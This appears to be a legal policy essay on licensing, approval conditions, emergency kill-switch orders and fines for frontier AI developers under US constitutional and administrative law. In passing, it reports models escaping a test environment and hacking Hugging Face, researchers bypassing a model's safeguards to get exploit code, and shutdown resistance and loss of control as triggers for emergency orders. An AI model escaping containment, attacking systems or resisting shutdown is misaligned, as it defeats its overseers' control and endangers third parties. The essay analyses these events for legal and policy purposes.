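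A licensing system is more likely to survive a free speech challenge than an order of that kind if it has the procedures set out in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965). Ronald Freedman showed a film at his Baltimore theater without submitting it to the state's censors, who admitted that they would have approved it. The Supreme Court reversed his conviction anyway, because a censor who can delay indefinitely never has to justify a refusal. The encryption rules that Bernstein challenged had much the same faults.

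| Safeguard from *Freedman* | What the encryption rules provided | What an AI approval step would need |
|---|---|---|
| A short, fixed time for the decision | 90 days, but no limit once officials referred an application to the president | A date by which the agency must approve the model or go to court |
| Prompt review by a court | None; internal appeals took a "reasonable time" | A quick hearing and a quick ruling |
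| The burden on the censor | Officials could refuse without going to court | The agency starts the case and proves the danger |

Schiff's MONITOR Act would make approval a condition of release, so a model would stay off the market while officials decided. A developer could fairly compare this to review by Maryland's film board. The fixed deadline would be the hardest safeguard for an AI agency to accept. In 1971 the Supreme Court gave customs officers 14 days to start a court case over seized photographs and 60 days to finish it. A judge might allow longer for a frontier model, which takes more work to assess than a photograph, but six months would probably not count as brief.

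Congress also has to choose what happens if the agency misses the deadline. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), from the Institute for Security and Technology, reviews a framework that would require CAISI to evaluate models before release but wouldn't let it block them. Developers could proceed if CAISI ran out of time. That would raise few prior-restraint problems, but the institute objects that the review would be only as effective as CAISI's staffing allows. If CAISI had too few evaluators, the default that courts would prefer would also let developers release untested models.

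MONITOR may not need all three safeguards. In *FW/PBS v. Dallas* (1990), a case about licensing sex shops, a plurality of the Supreme Court dropped the requirement that the city go to court first. The plurality reasoned that the city wasn't judging particular books or films, and that owners had a strong incentive to sue because their businesses depended on a license. A developer with a billion-dollar model has at least as strong an incentive. Stan reported that the Senate leaders' draft includes a right to challenge a block in court, which would provide the second safeguard if the court had to act quickly.

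A content-neutral permit system needs even fewer procedural safeguards. *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002) concerned a group that wanted to hold rallies for legalizing marijuana in a city park. Chicago required a permit for any event with more than 50 people, whatever its subject, and had to decide within 28 days. The Supreme Court unanimously held that the *Freedman* safeguards didn't apply, because the park district was protecting the grass and avoiding clashes between events. The system still needed standards clear enough for a court to review permit decisions.

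### Is a safety test content-neutral?

A rule requiring developers to protect their weights from theft is clearly content-neutral. A test of whether a model can break into a computer is probably content-neutral too, because evaluators care about the break-in and not about any idea the model expresses. A test of whether a model will explain how to culture a dangerous virus is harder to classify, because evaluators have to read the answers and the result depends on their subject.

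Mark and Scher expect an approval system to contain both kinds of rules. They prefer to describe safety tests as aimed at misaligned conduct, but they admit that the line is blurry and that safety training can unintentionally change a model's other outputs. If a court found a test content-based, it would apply strict scrutiny, which few laws survive. The government would have to show that the rule was narrowly tailored to a compelling interest.

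A rule against bioweapons assistance could survive a First Amendment challenge. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court let the government forbid Americans from teaching two designated terrorist groups how to resolve disputes peacefully. The Court did not require evidence that either group was about to attack the United States. Mark and Scher rely on the case because most evidence about AI catastrophes is also about future harm. They think a court would accept the danger of biological weapons more readily than the more abstract danger of losing control of a model.

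The paper concludes that courts will probably permit an approval system with clear standards, prompt decisions and judicial review. Mark presents the analysis as a starting point on a complex topic outside the supervising team's expertise, and that caution is warranted. Besides misreading *Bernstein* on object code, the paper says the precedent was lost because the government withdrew the case, when in fact the court withdrew the opinion. The conclusion still seems right to me for narrow tests of dangerous abilities, but too hopeful for anything broader.

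Courts sometimes loosen the rules further for national security. In 2023 the Ninth Circuit let the Justice Department censor a draft Twitter report on how many national security demands the company had received. EFF, a digital rights group, called the decision "disappointing, dangerous". An AI agency could cite the opinion, but its case would differ because a developer builds its model itself, whereas Twitter had learned the censored facts from the government.

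### Too much discretion

A law that lets officials refuse a speech license for any reason is invalid even if its procedures are good. In *City of Lakewood v. Plain Dealer Publishing Co.* (1988), an Ohio suburb required newspapers to get the mayor's permission before putting vending racks on public sidewalks, and the mayor could add any terms he deemed "necessary and reasonable". The Supreme Court struck this system down 4–3. A newspaper that needs the mayor's approval every year may criticize him less, and this self-censorship is hard to prove. Judge Fletcher found signs of it in *Bernstein*, where software vendors said they had kept quiet about the export rules for fear of annoying the officials who applied them.

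A clause allowing "such conditions as it considers necessary for safety" helps an AI agency defend a condition as authorized by Congress, but it also leaves the agency vulnerable on free speech grounds because it closely resembles the Lakewood ordinance. The July FRONTIER standard, which weighs a model's expected benefits against its catastrophic risk, would be a poor test for approving a release, because an official who disliked a company's politics could rate the benefits low. A list of specific dangers, each with a specified test, is much safer from a free speech challenge.

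The developer wouldn't have to apply and be refused before suing, because *Lakewood* lets a speaker challenge a licensing system without first applying for a license if the system gives officials unlimited discretion. A court could therefore block a badly drafted approval step before the agency had reviewed any models. This rule doesn't cover ordinary building permits, which come up too rarely to be useful for censorship, so a county could still require one for a data center.

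### What a developer can be made to say

Most AI laws so far, including those of California, New York and Illinois, require developers to publish information rather than ask permission. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, the July FRONTIER bill would require transparency reports from every developer that trains a model above the computing threshold, even developers too small to be required to publish a framework.

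The government's best precedent is *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985). An Ohio lawyer advertised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees, without mentioning that they would still owe court costs. The Supreme Court held that the state could make him add the missing fact. The government can require a business to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about its services if the requirement is reasonably related to preventing deception and isn't unduly burdensome. Many lower courts have since accepted other purposes, such as public health. In his separate opinion in *Moody*, Justice Thomas wanted the Court to reconsider *Zauderer*.

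Justice Thomas's majority opinion in *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018) had already narrowed *Zauderer*. California required licensed pregnancy centers, most of them opposed to abortion, to post a notice saying that the state offered free or low-cost abortions. The Court ruled 5–4 that *Zauderer* didn't apply, because the notice concerned the state's services, not the centers', and because abortion is controversial. Thomas also rejected the idea that people have weaker speech rights because they work in a licensed profession, since a state could then reduce anyone's rights by requiring a license. A licensed AI developer would quote that passage first when challenging a disclosure requirement.

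The Ninth Circuit applied these cases to technology companies twice in 2024. *X Corp. v. Bonta* concerned a law requiring large social media companies to report how they defined hate speech, extremism and disinformation, and what they did about each. The court thought this made companies take a position on contested political questions in categories the state had chosen, so it applied strict scrutiny and ruled for X. California gave up those provisions in a February 2025 settlement. In *NetChoice v. Bonta*, the court blocked a duty to assess whether online services exposed children to harmful content, even though companies would have sent the assessments to the state rather than the public. The court added that a duty to measure and report other kinds of risk might be allowed.

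That remark is important for AI because reports on catastrophic risk usually mix measurements with predictions. Climate disclosures do too. One California law requires large companies to report their greenhouse gas emissions, and another requires them to publish their climate-related financial risks. A trial judge refused to block either law in August 2025. In November, the Ninth Circuit blocked the financial-risk law during the appeal but let the emissions law go ahead. The court gave no reasons, and a temporary order isn't a ruling on the merits, but the order roughly separates measurements from predictions.

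| Required statement | What kind of statement it is | Likely treatment |
|---|---|---|
| The model's score on a named virology test | Fact | *Zauderer*; probably lawful |
| The date and cause of a theft of weights | Fact | *Zauderer*; probably lawful |
| The developer's estimate of the chance of a mass-casualty attack | Prediction | Uncertain; stronger if the developer chooses its own words |
| A government-written warning that the model may cause catastrophe | Disputed claim | Vulnerable |
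| How the developer defines and limits extremist content | Political judgment | Strict scrutiny under *X Corp.* |

A required warning can fail a First Amendment challenge even when a respected body supports it. In 2023 the Ninth Circuit ruled against a mandatory cancer warning for the weedkiller glyphosate. A World Health Organization agency had called the chemical probably carcinogenic, but the Environmental Protection Agency and most other regulators disagreed, so the court found the warning neither purely factual nor uncontroversial. Experts disagree at least as much about whether AI will cause a catastrophe.

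California's AB 2013, the training-data law that xAI is also challenging as a taking, mostly requires companies to disclose facts, such as the size of a dataset and the dates when they collected it. They must also describe how the datasets further the system's intended purpose, which takes some explanation in their own words. Judge Bernal refused to block the law on either the takings claim or the speech claim, and xAI has appealed. A bill from Senators Schiff and John Curtis would require a narrower disclosure. Before releasing a model, developers would give the Register of Copyrights a summary of the copyrighted works in their training data (Senator Schiff's office, 2026).

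Agencies can avoid much of this trouble by asking for test results and letting readers draw their own conclusions. If an agency also wants the developer's opinion of the risk, it should let the developer write that opinion in its own words, dispute the premise, and explain how uncertain the opinion is.

### Conditions on what a model may say

License conditions that dictate what opinions a model expresses are the most vulnerable to a free speech challenge. Suppose an agency required every licensed model to be politically balanced, or to avoid "divisive" answers about race. In *Moody*, the majority held that a state may not interfere with private speech "to advance its own vision of ideological balance", and Texas had defended its law in almost those terms. The AIDS funding case supports the same conclusion, because the government has no more right to control what someone professes through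 a license than through a grant. Officials have more freedom when choosing a model for government staff to use.

If model outputs weren't speech, the First Amendment would do little to limit such conditions. A supporter of First Amendment protection for outputs, quoted in Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech*, gave the example of a law under which chatbots could recognize only two genders. That example gives even judges who like AI safety laws a good reason to be wary of treating outputs as conduct, since a later government would have the same power.

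A developer's speech may also include what it writes before the model answers anyone. Some companies publish a "constitution", which sets out the character and values they want a model to have. An article in Lawfare argues that these documents contain protected expression. If so, a license condition that required a company to change its constitution would interfere with something that people demonstrably wrote and meant, and Barrett's doubts about missing human choices would be much weaker.

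A rule against deception can still violate the First Amendment. In August 2025 a federal judge in California struck down a state law against deceptive AI-made election content, finding that it restricted too much political speech, including satire. A requirement that a chatbot tell users it is a machine should fare better under *Zauderer*, because the disclosure is short, true and about the product.

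Mark and Scher compare a ban on bioweapon instructions with the Chinese model DeepSeek R1, which changes the subject when users ask about the Tiananmen Square protests. Both restrict text, but the Chinese restriction suppresses an opinion about the government, while the ban withholds instructions for killing people. American courts recognize that difference. In *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997), a federal appeals court let the families of three murder victims sue the publisher of a contract-killing manual that the murderer had followed. However, the publisher had conceded, for the sake of argument, that it meant to help criminals, and no AI developer would concede that.

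A condition on dangerous capabilities can still restrict too much speech. A rule that a model must never discuss pathogens would stop it from telling a nursing student how anthrax spreads, and a court would ask why the same facts are allowed in library books. The agency would do better to prohibit usable, step-by-step help with making a weapon, test for that help, and show that the model offers attackers something they couldn't easily find elsewhere.

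## Changing, suspending and enforcing conditions after a license is granted

A safety test that was adequate when an agency licensed a model may be useless six months later, because users have found a way past the safeguards or the developer has given the model new tools. The agency may then want to add conditions, suspend the license, or fine a developer that broke its terms. By then the developer has built a business on the license, and the law protects license holders more than applicants.

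A rule for the whole industry raises the fewest objections. In *Bi-Metallic Investment Co. v. State Board of Equalization* (1915), the Supreme Court held that officials need not give every affected owner a hearing on a general measure, in that case Colorado's 40 percent increase in the taxable value of all property in Denver. But rules are slow to change. Under the July FRONTIER text from the U.S. House of Representatives, the regulator would review its minimum requirements for safety frameworks every year, and each change would need public notice and comment. The bill's auditors, called verification organizations, would react faster, with seven days to file a new report after deciding that their earlier finding of acceptable safety no longer held.

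An order aimed at one license is quicker than a rule, but the agency then has to deal with that developer individually.

### A warning and a chance to comply

Section 558(c) of the APA requires an agency to notify a license holder in writing before it starts proceedings to withdraw, suspend, revoke or annul the license. The notice must state which facts or conduct may justify the action, and the agency must give the holder an "opportunity to demonstrate or achieve compliance". In *Blackwell College of Business v. Attorney General* (1971), immigration officials had withdrawn a college's approval to enroll foreign students. The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. ruled for the college because the officials had given it neither proper notice nor a chance to fix the problems.

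The APA's definition of licensing includes amending a license, but amendment isn't listed in the warning requirement. An agency could therefore add a new test to a license without first giving this warning, unless the licensing act required one. A developer might argue that a test it can't pass for a year amounts to a suspension, and a court would probably look at the test's practical effect.

The first of section 558(c)'s two exceptions covers willful violations, and courts have disagreed about whether carelessness is enough. Skipping a required test to meet a launch date is willful under any definition, but a developer whose model turns out to have an ability that nobody tested for has not acted willfully.

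The second exception applies when "public health, interest, or safety requires otherwise". The Federal Aviation Administration used such a power after a DC-10 airliner lost an engine on takeoff from Chicago in May 1979 and crashed, killing 273 people. It suspended the design approval for every DC-10 on 6 June and restored it 37 days later. An AI agency could similarly suspend a model's license after discovering that the model could escape its developer's control. The agency should record why a warning would have been too dangerous, since "public interest" could otherwise be used to justify skipping the warning in almost any case.

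Under Section 558(c), if the holder of a license for a continuing activity applies for renewal on time, the old license also stays in force until the agency decides on the application. Congress could limit AI licenses to one year so that the agency could revise the terms at each renewal, but if the agency had too few staff to decide renewals promptly, the outdated terms would stay in force.

### When a license becomes property

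The Constitution separately forbids the government to deprive anyone of property without due process of law. An applicant usually has no property interest in a license that officials may refuse at their discretion. But once the agency issues a license that it can revoke only for stated reasons, the holder has a legitimate claim to keep it, and that claim counts as property. This procedural protection can secure a fair hearing, but it doesn't guarantee that the developer keeps the license or receives compensation for losing it.

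Congress could try to avoid this by making licenses revocable at will. But it can't give holders a secure license and then specify an inadequate procedure for taking it away. The Supreme Court rejected that approach in *Cleveland Board of Education v. Loudermill* (1985), a case about public employees whom the law protected from dismissal without cause.

A state can sometimes suspend a license before holding a hearing. New York suspended John Barchi, a harness racing trainer, for 15 days after one of his horses tested positive for a drug. In *Barry v. Barchi* (1979), the Supreme Court accepted that the state could suspend him based on the test result before hearing his side. But state law set no deadline for the hearing and gave officials another 30 days after it to decide, so a trainer could serve the whole suspension before learning whether it was justified. The Court held that this violated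 due process.

How soon a hearing must follow a suspension depends on what is at stake. In *FDIC v. Mallen* (1988), the Court upheld a law under which a bank official facing criminal charges might wait 90 days for a decision on his suspension. But a grand jury had already found probable cause against him. An AI agency acting on one evaluator's report would have weaker evidence, and 90 days is a large part of a frontier model's commercial life.

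### Reasons for changing the terms

Even after a proper hearing, a court can set aside a new condition as "arbitrary" or "capricious" under the APA. Judges ask whether the agency considered the relevant evidence and explained how that evidence led to its decision, not whether they would have chosen the same condition.

In *FCC v. Fox Television Stations* (2009), the Supreme Court held that an agency changing its policy need not prove that the new policy is better than the old one. The agency must acknowledge the change and give good reasons for it, and it must explain in more detail if the new policy rests on facts that contradict its earlier findings or if people have relied heavily on the old policy. Suppose an agency approves a model's safeguards in January, and the developer then signs three-year contracts with hospitals. If the agency orders the developer in June to shut off the hospitals'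 access, it should explain what changed and whether a narrower restriction would have worked.

The Court applied these rules to a licensing program in *FDA v. Wages and White Lion Investments* (2025). Makers of flavored vaping liquids complained that the FDA had told applicants they might not need long-term studies, then rejected their applications for lacking strong evidence. A federal appeals court agreed, calling this a "surprise switcheroo". The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed because it found the refusals close enough to the earlier guidance. The case suggests that an AI agency can tighten what it expects from applicants as it learns, as long as it hasn't promised in its early guidance that a particular test will be enough.

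Scientific uncertainty also tends to help the agency. In *Baltimore Gas & Electric Co. v. NRDC* (1983), the Court told judges to be especially deferential when an agency makes predictions in its own field "at the frontiers of science". But deference doesn't protect an agency that ignores the evidence, as the case about trackers on charter boats showed.

### The nuclear backfit rule

Nuclear plants operate for decades, so the Nuclear Regulatory Commission has had to decide when a plant that met the rules at its opening must meet newer ones. It does so under the backfit rule, 10 CFR 50.109. A backfit is a change to a plant's equipment, design, procedures or organization that results from a new requirement or from a new official interpretation of an old one.

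Before imposing a backfit, the commission must normally show that the change would substantially increase the overall protection of the public or of national security, and that this increase justifies the direct and indirect costs. Its analysis must cover the change in accident risk, the cost of any shutdown, and whether the extra equipment would create new dangers by making the plant more complicated. The last item applies well to AI, because an attacker could break into a monitoring system that can read a developer's most sensitive data.

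The cost test does not apply when the change is necessary for adequate protection of the public, and the commission must then require it. Cost may still affect how the plant complies, and the operator can ordinarily choose among methods that work. The commission may also redefine what level of protection is adequate. In 1987 a federal appeals court struck down a 1985 revision of the rule because it left unclear whether cost could affect that level. The same court upheld the corrected rule in 1989. The commission relied on the adequate-protection exception in 2012, after the Fukushima disaster, when it ordered American plants to prepare for a long loss of power.

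Another exception covers changes that bring a plant into compliance with existing requirements. Officials might be tempted to use it whenever they reinterpret a rule. In 2015 commission staff told Exelon that two plants in Illinois didn't comply with requirements on safety valves, although the staff had accepted the company's analysis years earlier. The agency's top staff official reversed them in 2016, because this was a new opinion about the old rules and not a newly discovered violation. (In May 2025 President Trump ordered the commission to overhaul all its regulations within 18 months, so this account describes the rule in its long-standing form.)

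The cost test would be harder to apply to AI. Suppose a new monitoring requirement costs a developer $3 million a year and halves the chance of an accident that would do $10 billion of damage. If the chance was 1 in 1,000 a year, the requirement prevents $5 million of expected damage a year and passes. If it was 1 in 10,000, the requirement prevents only $500,000 and fails. Nuclear engineers estimate such probabilities from decades of data on pumps and valves. Frontier models have no such data, so the result would depend on whose estimate was used.

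An AI agency would therefore rely heavily on the adequate-protection exception, and Congress would need to define adequate protection. The July FRONTIER standard can't serve as that definition unchanged, because it weighs a model's risks against its benefits, while the nuclear exception sets a minimum that a plant must meet however useful its electricity is.

### Emergency orders

The House's July FRONTIER text doesn't license developers, but it contains a detailed emergency procedure. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, proposed a rival bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026). Lieu introduced it on 23 July, days after OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face, according to Politico's *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026).

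| | FRONTIER Act, July text | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who orders | Commerce Secretary, after consulting the Under Secretary for AI Security | Homeland Security Secretary, after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence |
| Required finding | A present or impending catastrophic risk | A "covered incident" has occurred, such as loss of control, resistance to shutdown, or unintended conduct that kills at least 10 people or does $100 million of damage |
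| Duration | Up to 45 days for a provisional order; 90 days for a final one, renewable on a new finding | No stated limit |
| First appeal | Hearing and decision within 30 days of the developer's request | Petition within 48 hours; if the Secretary doesn't answer within five days, the petition fails |
| Court review | Federal trial court in Washington, normally only after a final order | Federal appeals court in Washington, within 60 days of the order |
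| Highest fine for disobeying | $10 million per violation per day | $20 million per day |

FRONTIER's procedure should satisfy due process. The Secretary would have to give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem before issuing even a provisional order, unless the danger was too imminent to allow it. At the hearing, the developer could see the information behind the order, and the Secretary would have to show that adequate evidence supported it. If the Secretary served a provisional order on 1 March and the developer asked for a hearing that day, a decision would be due by 31 March. The order would lapse by 7 April unless a final one had replaced it.

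Until then, courts could hear only a claim that the emergency provisions, or the Secretary's structure or authority under the act, violated the Constitution. A claim that a single order violated the developer's free speech rights doesn't clearly fit that exception. A court would probably hear it anyway, because the Supreme Court held in *Webster v. Doe* (1988) that Congress must speak very clearly to bar constitutional claims. If the developer sued after a final order, the order would stay in force during the case unless the judge suspended it.

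The July text would also make this procedure the only way for federal officials, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. That would protect developers from officials who might otherwise use a law with fewer safeguards. It also means a badly drafted definition of catastrophic risk would leave a gap in the government's emergency powers.

The Kill Switch bill's weakness as a safety measure is that the Secretary can act only after something goes wrong. The bill also excludes events during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that OpenAI said the Hugging Face hack happened during an internal evaluation, so the company could argue that the bill would not have covered the incident that prompted it. The government would have a good answer, because the bill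 defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, which the models had left.

A developer's main objection would be that the bill sets no end date for a shutdown. The bill requires action "proportionate" to the incident, but it doesn't require the Secretary to lift a shutdown once the danger has passed. A developer that missed the 60-day deadline for going to court might have to ask the Secretary for relief and then sue if the Secretary refused.

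Hashim and colleagues report that the SAFE draft would let the Commerce Secretary issue emergency halting orders almost immediately after enactment, long before most of the act took effect. An early emergency power makes sense, but officials would be using it before they had the evaluators and safety standards that would normally supply the evidence. If a developer sued and no special review procedure applied, a federal trial court would review the order under the ordinary APA standard and could suspend it while the case was pending.

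### Fines and the right to a jury

An agency that discovers a violation may prefer to fine the developer and leave the model in use. For decades, many federal agencies imposed such fines in hearings before judges on their own staff. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court restricted the practice. The Securities and Exchange Commission had ordered a hedge fund manager, George Jarkesy, and his firm to pay $300,000 for securities fraud. The Court held 6 to 3 that the Seventh Amendment entitled them to a jury trial, because the charge closely resembled a common-law fraud claim and the fine was meant to punish.

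Davis Wright Tremaine's *Supreme Court Upholds FCC Forfeiture Regime, Clarifying Limits of Jarkesy* (2026) overstates *Jarkesy* by describing it as barring civil fines in agency hearings generally. The Court distinguished, but did not overrule, *Atlas Roofing Co. v. Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission* (1977), which let an agency impose fines without a jury for violations of workplace safety rules that had no common-law equivalent. A duty to test a model for bioweapons assistance looks more like one of those rules, while a charge that a developer lied about the results looks more like fraud.

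The next major test came after the FCC fined AT&T about $57 million and Verizon about $47 million for mishandling customers' location data. Both companies paid and then sued. AT&T won in one appeals court and Verizon lost in another, according to Mayer Brown's *Supreme Court Upholds FCC's Authority to Issue Non-Final Forfeiture Orders* (2026). On 4 June 2026, in *FCC v. AT&T*, the Supreme Court ruled for the FCC by 8 votes to 1.

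Chief Justice Roberts reasoned that the FCC's orders don't conclusively settle a case. Insurance Journal's *Supreme Court Says Quick Jury Trial Not Needed on FCC Fines* (2026) explains that a company doesn't have to pay right away. If it refuses, the Justice Department must sue to collect, and the company can then have a jury decide the matter from scratch. Justice Thomas dissented, writing that a government seeking someone's property "must go through an Article III court", an ordinary federal court (quoted in Roll Call, 2026). Radio Ink's *SCOTUS Rules FCC Penalties Require Jury to Collect* describes a narrower dissent, in which Thomas accepted the system but wanted relief for two companies that had already paid.

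A fine that nobody has to pay until the government sues can be a weak deterrent. Radio Ink describes a man who has broadcast without a license since at least 2012 and has collected FCC fines since 2013. A frontier developer has more to lose, because it will need the agency's approval again. But the agency could exploit that need by hinting that an unpaid fine will slow the next license, and the developer would pay without a jury trial. The Communications Act limits this pressure by barring the FCC from using a proposed fine against a company in other proceedings until the company pays or a court orders payment.

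FRONTIER's fines of up to $1 million per violation per day avoid the jury-trial problem in *Jarkesy*. Under the House's July text, the Attorney General, or a state attorney general who had opted in, would have to sue to collect them, so a developer could ask for a jury from the start. In *Tull v. United States* (1987), a pollution case, the Supreme Court held that the jury decides whether the defendant broke the law and the judge may set the amount of the penalty. Jurors in a FRONTIER case might therefore have to decide whether a company followed its own technical safety framework.

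The penalty could depend on how the judge counts violations. If a framework lacked three required elements for 60 days, the text doesn't specify whether that would be one violation, with a maximum penalty of $60 million, or three, with a maximum of $180 million. A company that barely qualified as a large developer, with just over $50 million in revenue over three years, could owe all of that revenue after 50 days of a single violation. The Eighth Amendment forbids excessive fines, but the Supreme Court has never decided whether that protection applies to corporations.

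The Kill Switch bill is riskier for the government. After a departmental hearing, the Homeland Security Secretary could assess fines of up to $2 million a day for ordinary violations, and $20 million for disobeying an emergency order. The bill doesn't provide for a jury or specify how the government would collect the fines. Officials could cite *Atlas Roofing* to defend the lack of a jury, since no common-law claim resembles a duty to maintain an off switch. But adding the FCC's collection procedure to the bill would remove most of the doubt.

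### Whether an auditor may have the last word

Private auditors would often be the first to find a violation. The Constitution allows them to advise the government and do much of the government's work, but not to govern other companies on their own authority. In *Carter v. Carter Coal Co.* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let the larger coal producers set wages and hours for the other producers. Four years later, in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal Co. v. Adkins*, it upheld a system in which industry boards proposed coal prices and a federal commission made the final decision.

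Courts now disagree about how closely officials must supervise a private regulator that also enforces rules. In 2020 Congress empowered a private body, the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority, to write and enforce national rules on doping and track safety. In 2022 the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, held the law unconstitutional because the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had too little control over the rules. Congress then let the FTC change the rules.

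That satisfied the Sixth Circuit in 2023, which reasoned that the FTC could also control enforcement by rewriting the rules and reversing penalties. In 2024 the Fifth Circuit accepted the new rulemaking arrangement but still rejected the enforcement arrangement, because the private authority decided whom to investigate, search and charge, and the FTC became involved only at the end. The Eighth Circuit agreed with the Sixth. In June 2025 the Supreme Court set aside the Fifth and Eighth Circuit decisions and told both courts to reconsider in light of *Consumers' Research*, the telephone subsidy case.

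*Consumers' Research* gives some support for using private AI auditors. A private company runs the telephone fund and calculates the figures behind each quarter's charge, which take effect if the FCC does not act within 14 days. The Court found no improper delegation because the FCC keeps the power to decide. But calculating a charge is a much smaller job than investigating and punishing a company.

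The closest precedent for a private body that can shut a company down involves the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates stockbrokers under the SEC's supervision. FINRA tried to expel a brokerage, Alpine Securities, through a fast-track process. The SEC could review an expulsion, but the expulsion would take effect first and probably destroy the firm. In November 2024 the federal appeals court in Washington held that expelling Alpine before SEC review was likely unconstitutional, and barred FINRA from doing so until the SEC had reviewed the decision or the time for seeking review had passed. The court let the rest of the proceeding continue. The Supreme Court declined to hear Alpine's appeal in June 2025.

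Under the July FRONTIER text, a verification organization would assess a developer at least every six months and recommend fixes. The developer would have 14 days to describe its response, and the organization would have another seven to judge whether that response was adequate. The bill's penalty clauses do not make rejecting the recommendations a violation in itself. An organization that saw an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer it to the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours, and only the Secretary could stop the model. The regulator could also order a new assessment at any time to check an auditor's findings.

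A law that made an auditor's certificate a condition of release would be much more vulnerable. If the auditor refused, the model would stay off the market even though no official had decided it was dangerous, much as Alpine would have closed before the SEC looked at its case. MONITOR reduces this problem by leaving approval to the government, as long as officials can quickly overrule an auditor in either direction.

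Officials also have practical reasons to review an auditor's favorable reports. Under the July text, the developer chooses and pays its verification organization. That organization would be immune from suits over a catastrophe unless someone proved willful misconduct that caused death or serious injury. If it approved a dangerous model, the main penalty would be losing its own license, normally only after the regulator had discovered the mistake.

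## Conditions imposed without a licensing statute

A court can usually test a license condition by comparing it with the statute that created the license. In 2026, without any licensing statute, the US government got frontier developers to provide early access, add safeguards and promise audits. A developer that objected had to find some other law that officials had broken and be willing to sue the people whose approval it wanted. Schiff's MONITOR Act would turn part of the government's practice into law.

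### Eighteen days in June

The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June, gave several departments 60 days to design a voluntary framework for models with advanced hacking abilities. Officials would use a classified test to identify these models. A developer could then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, and could work with officials to choose those partners. Section 3(c) provides that nothing in this part of the order authorizes "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models.

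On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to selected organizations for defensive security work. Three days later Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent the company a letter requiring it to get an individual license before exporting either model or giving any foreign national access, including its own foreign employees in the United States. *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (News Times, 2026), a Bloomberg report, notes that Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary.

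Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone.

The letter followed a report that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable's safeguards. They had got the model to find several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, relays the administration's side from David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, who said that the bypass could produce a working cyberweapon and that officials imposed the controls only after Anthropic refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Baran (2026), in *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, adds that reviewers at the National Security Agency had also raised concerns.

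Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every other model the company tested, including much weaker ones, could write the same exploit code. Anthropic had an interest in that result, but it named the models, so others could check the claim. The government published no evidence of its own.

On 26 June Lutnick let a list of approved organizations use Mythos again, and on 30 June he lifted the controls on both models. According to DW, the German broadcaster, Anthropic had promised in return to detect and address security risks, cooperate on protocols for current and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the license requirement "should circumstances change or should Anthropic fail to adhere to its commitments", as quoted by Spencer Fane.

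Anthropic's own list of commitments is longer. The company promised the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, staff to help government evaluators, and a significant amount of computing power for government testing and research. An agency with a licensing statute would probably have asked for much the same things, but the developer could then have asked a court whether the statute allowed those requests.

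### From GPT-5.6 to the December deadlines

OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6 on 26 June, while Anthropic's models were still under export controls. At the government's request, OpenAI limited the first release to a small group of partners and told officials who the partners were. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that this "short-term step" was the best way to reach a broader release within weeks. The administration cleared the broader release on 8 July.

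In early August the administration reportedly finished the framework that Trump had ordered in June, but it did not publish it. Developers outside the talks therefore can't tell which models it covers or what officials expect.

A more public agreement followed on 29 September, when Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business signed a White House accord on internal controls, outside audits and review by independent board committees. Trump called it "morally binding" (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). Nobody announced a way to enforce it, though House Speaker Mike Johnson referred to "consequences" for companies that fell short (Gold and Talcott, 2026, *Trump, Johnson preview a new AI self-policing pact*).

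The accord had no deadlines until December, when the companies agreed on some with the government's Super Intelligence (SI) Force, a task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. In October, DiMolfetta (2026), in *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar*, reported that the task force had been given 120 days to analyze AI's risks and opportunities. Each company is to form an internal safety-monitoring team, hire an outside auditor and publish a timetable for technical controls by 31 December, and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, points out that the pledges are still voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. A company could therefore meet the December auditing requirement by signing a contract with an auditor.

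### Voluntary cooperation or a license?

The administration describes all this as self-regulation, with the June controls as a reluctant exception for one company. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* counters that officials now decide what standards a model must meet, who gets it first and when the public gets access. The think tank accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, but objects to the secrecy and the lack of congressional authority. It warns that officials could secretly demand control over a model's output as a condition of release.

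"De facto" is too weak a term for Anthropic's situation in June, because the company needed an actual license to serve foreign users. Lutnick used the language of licensing even when he announced that the controls were ending, writing that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", according to CyberScoop.

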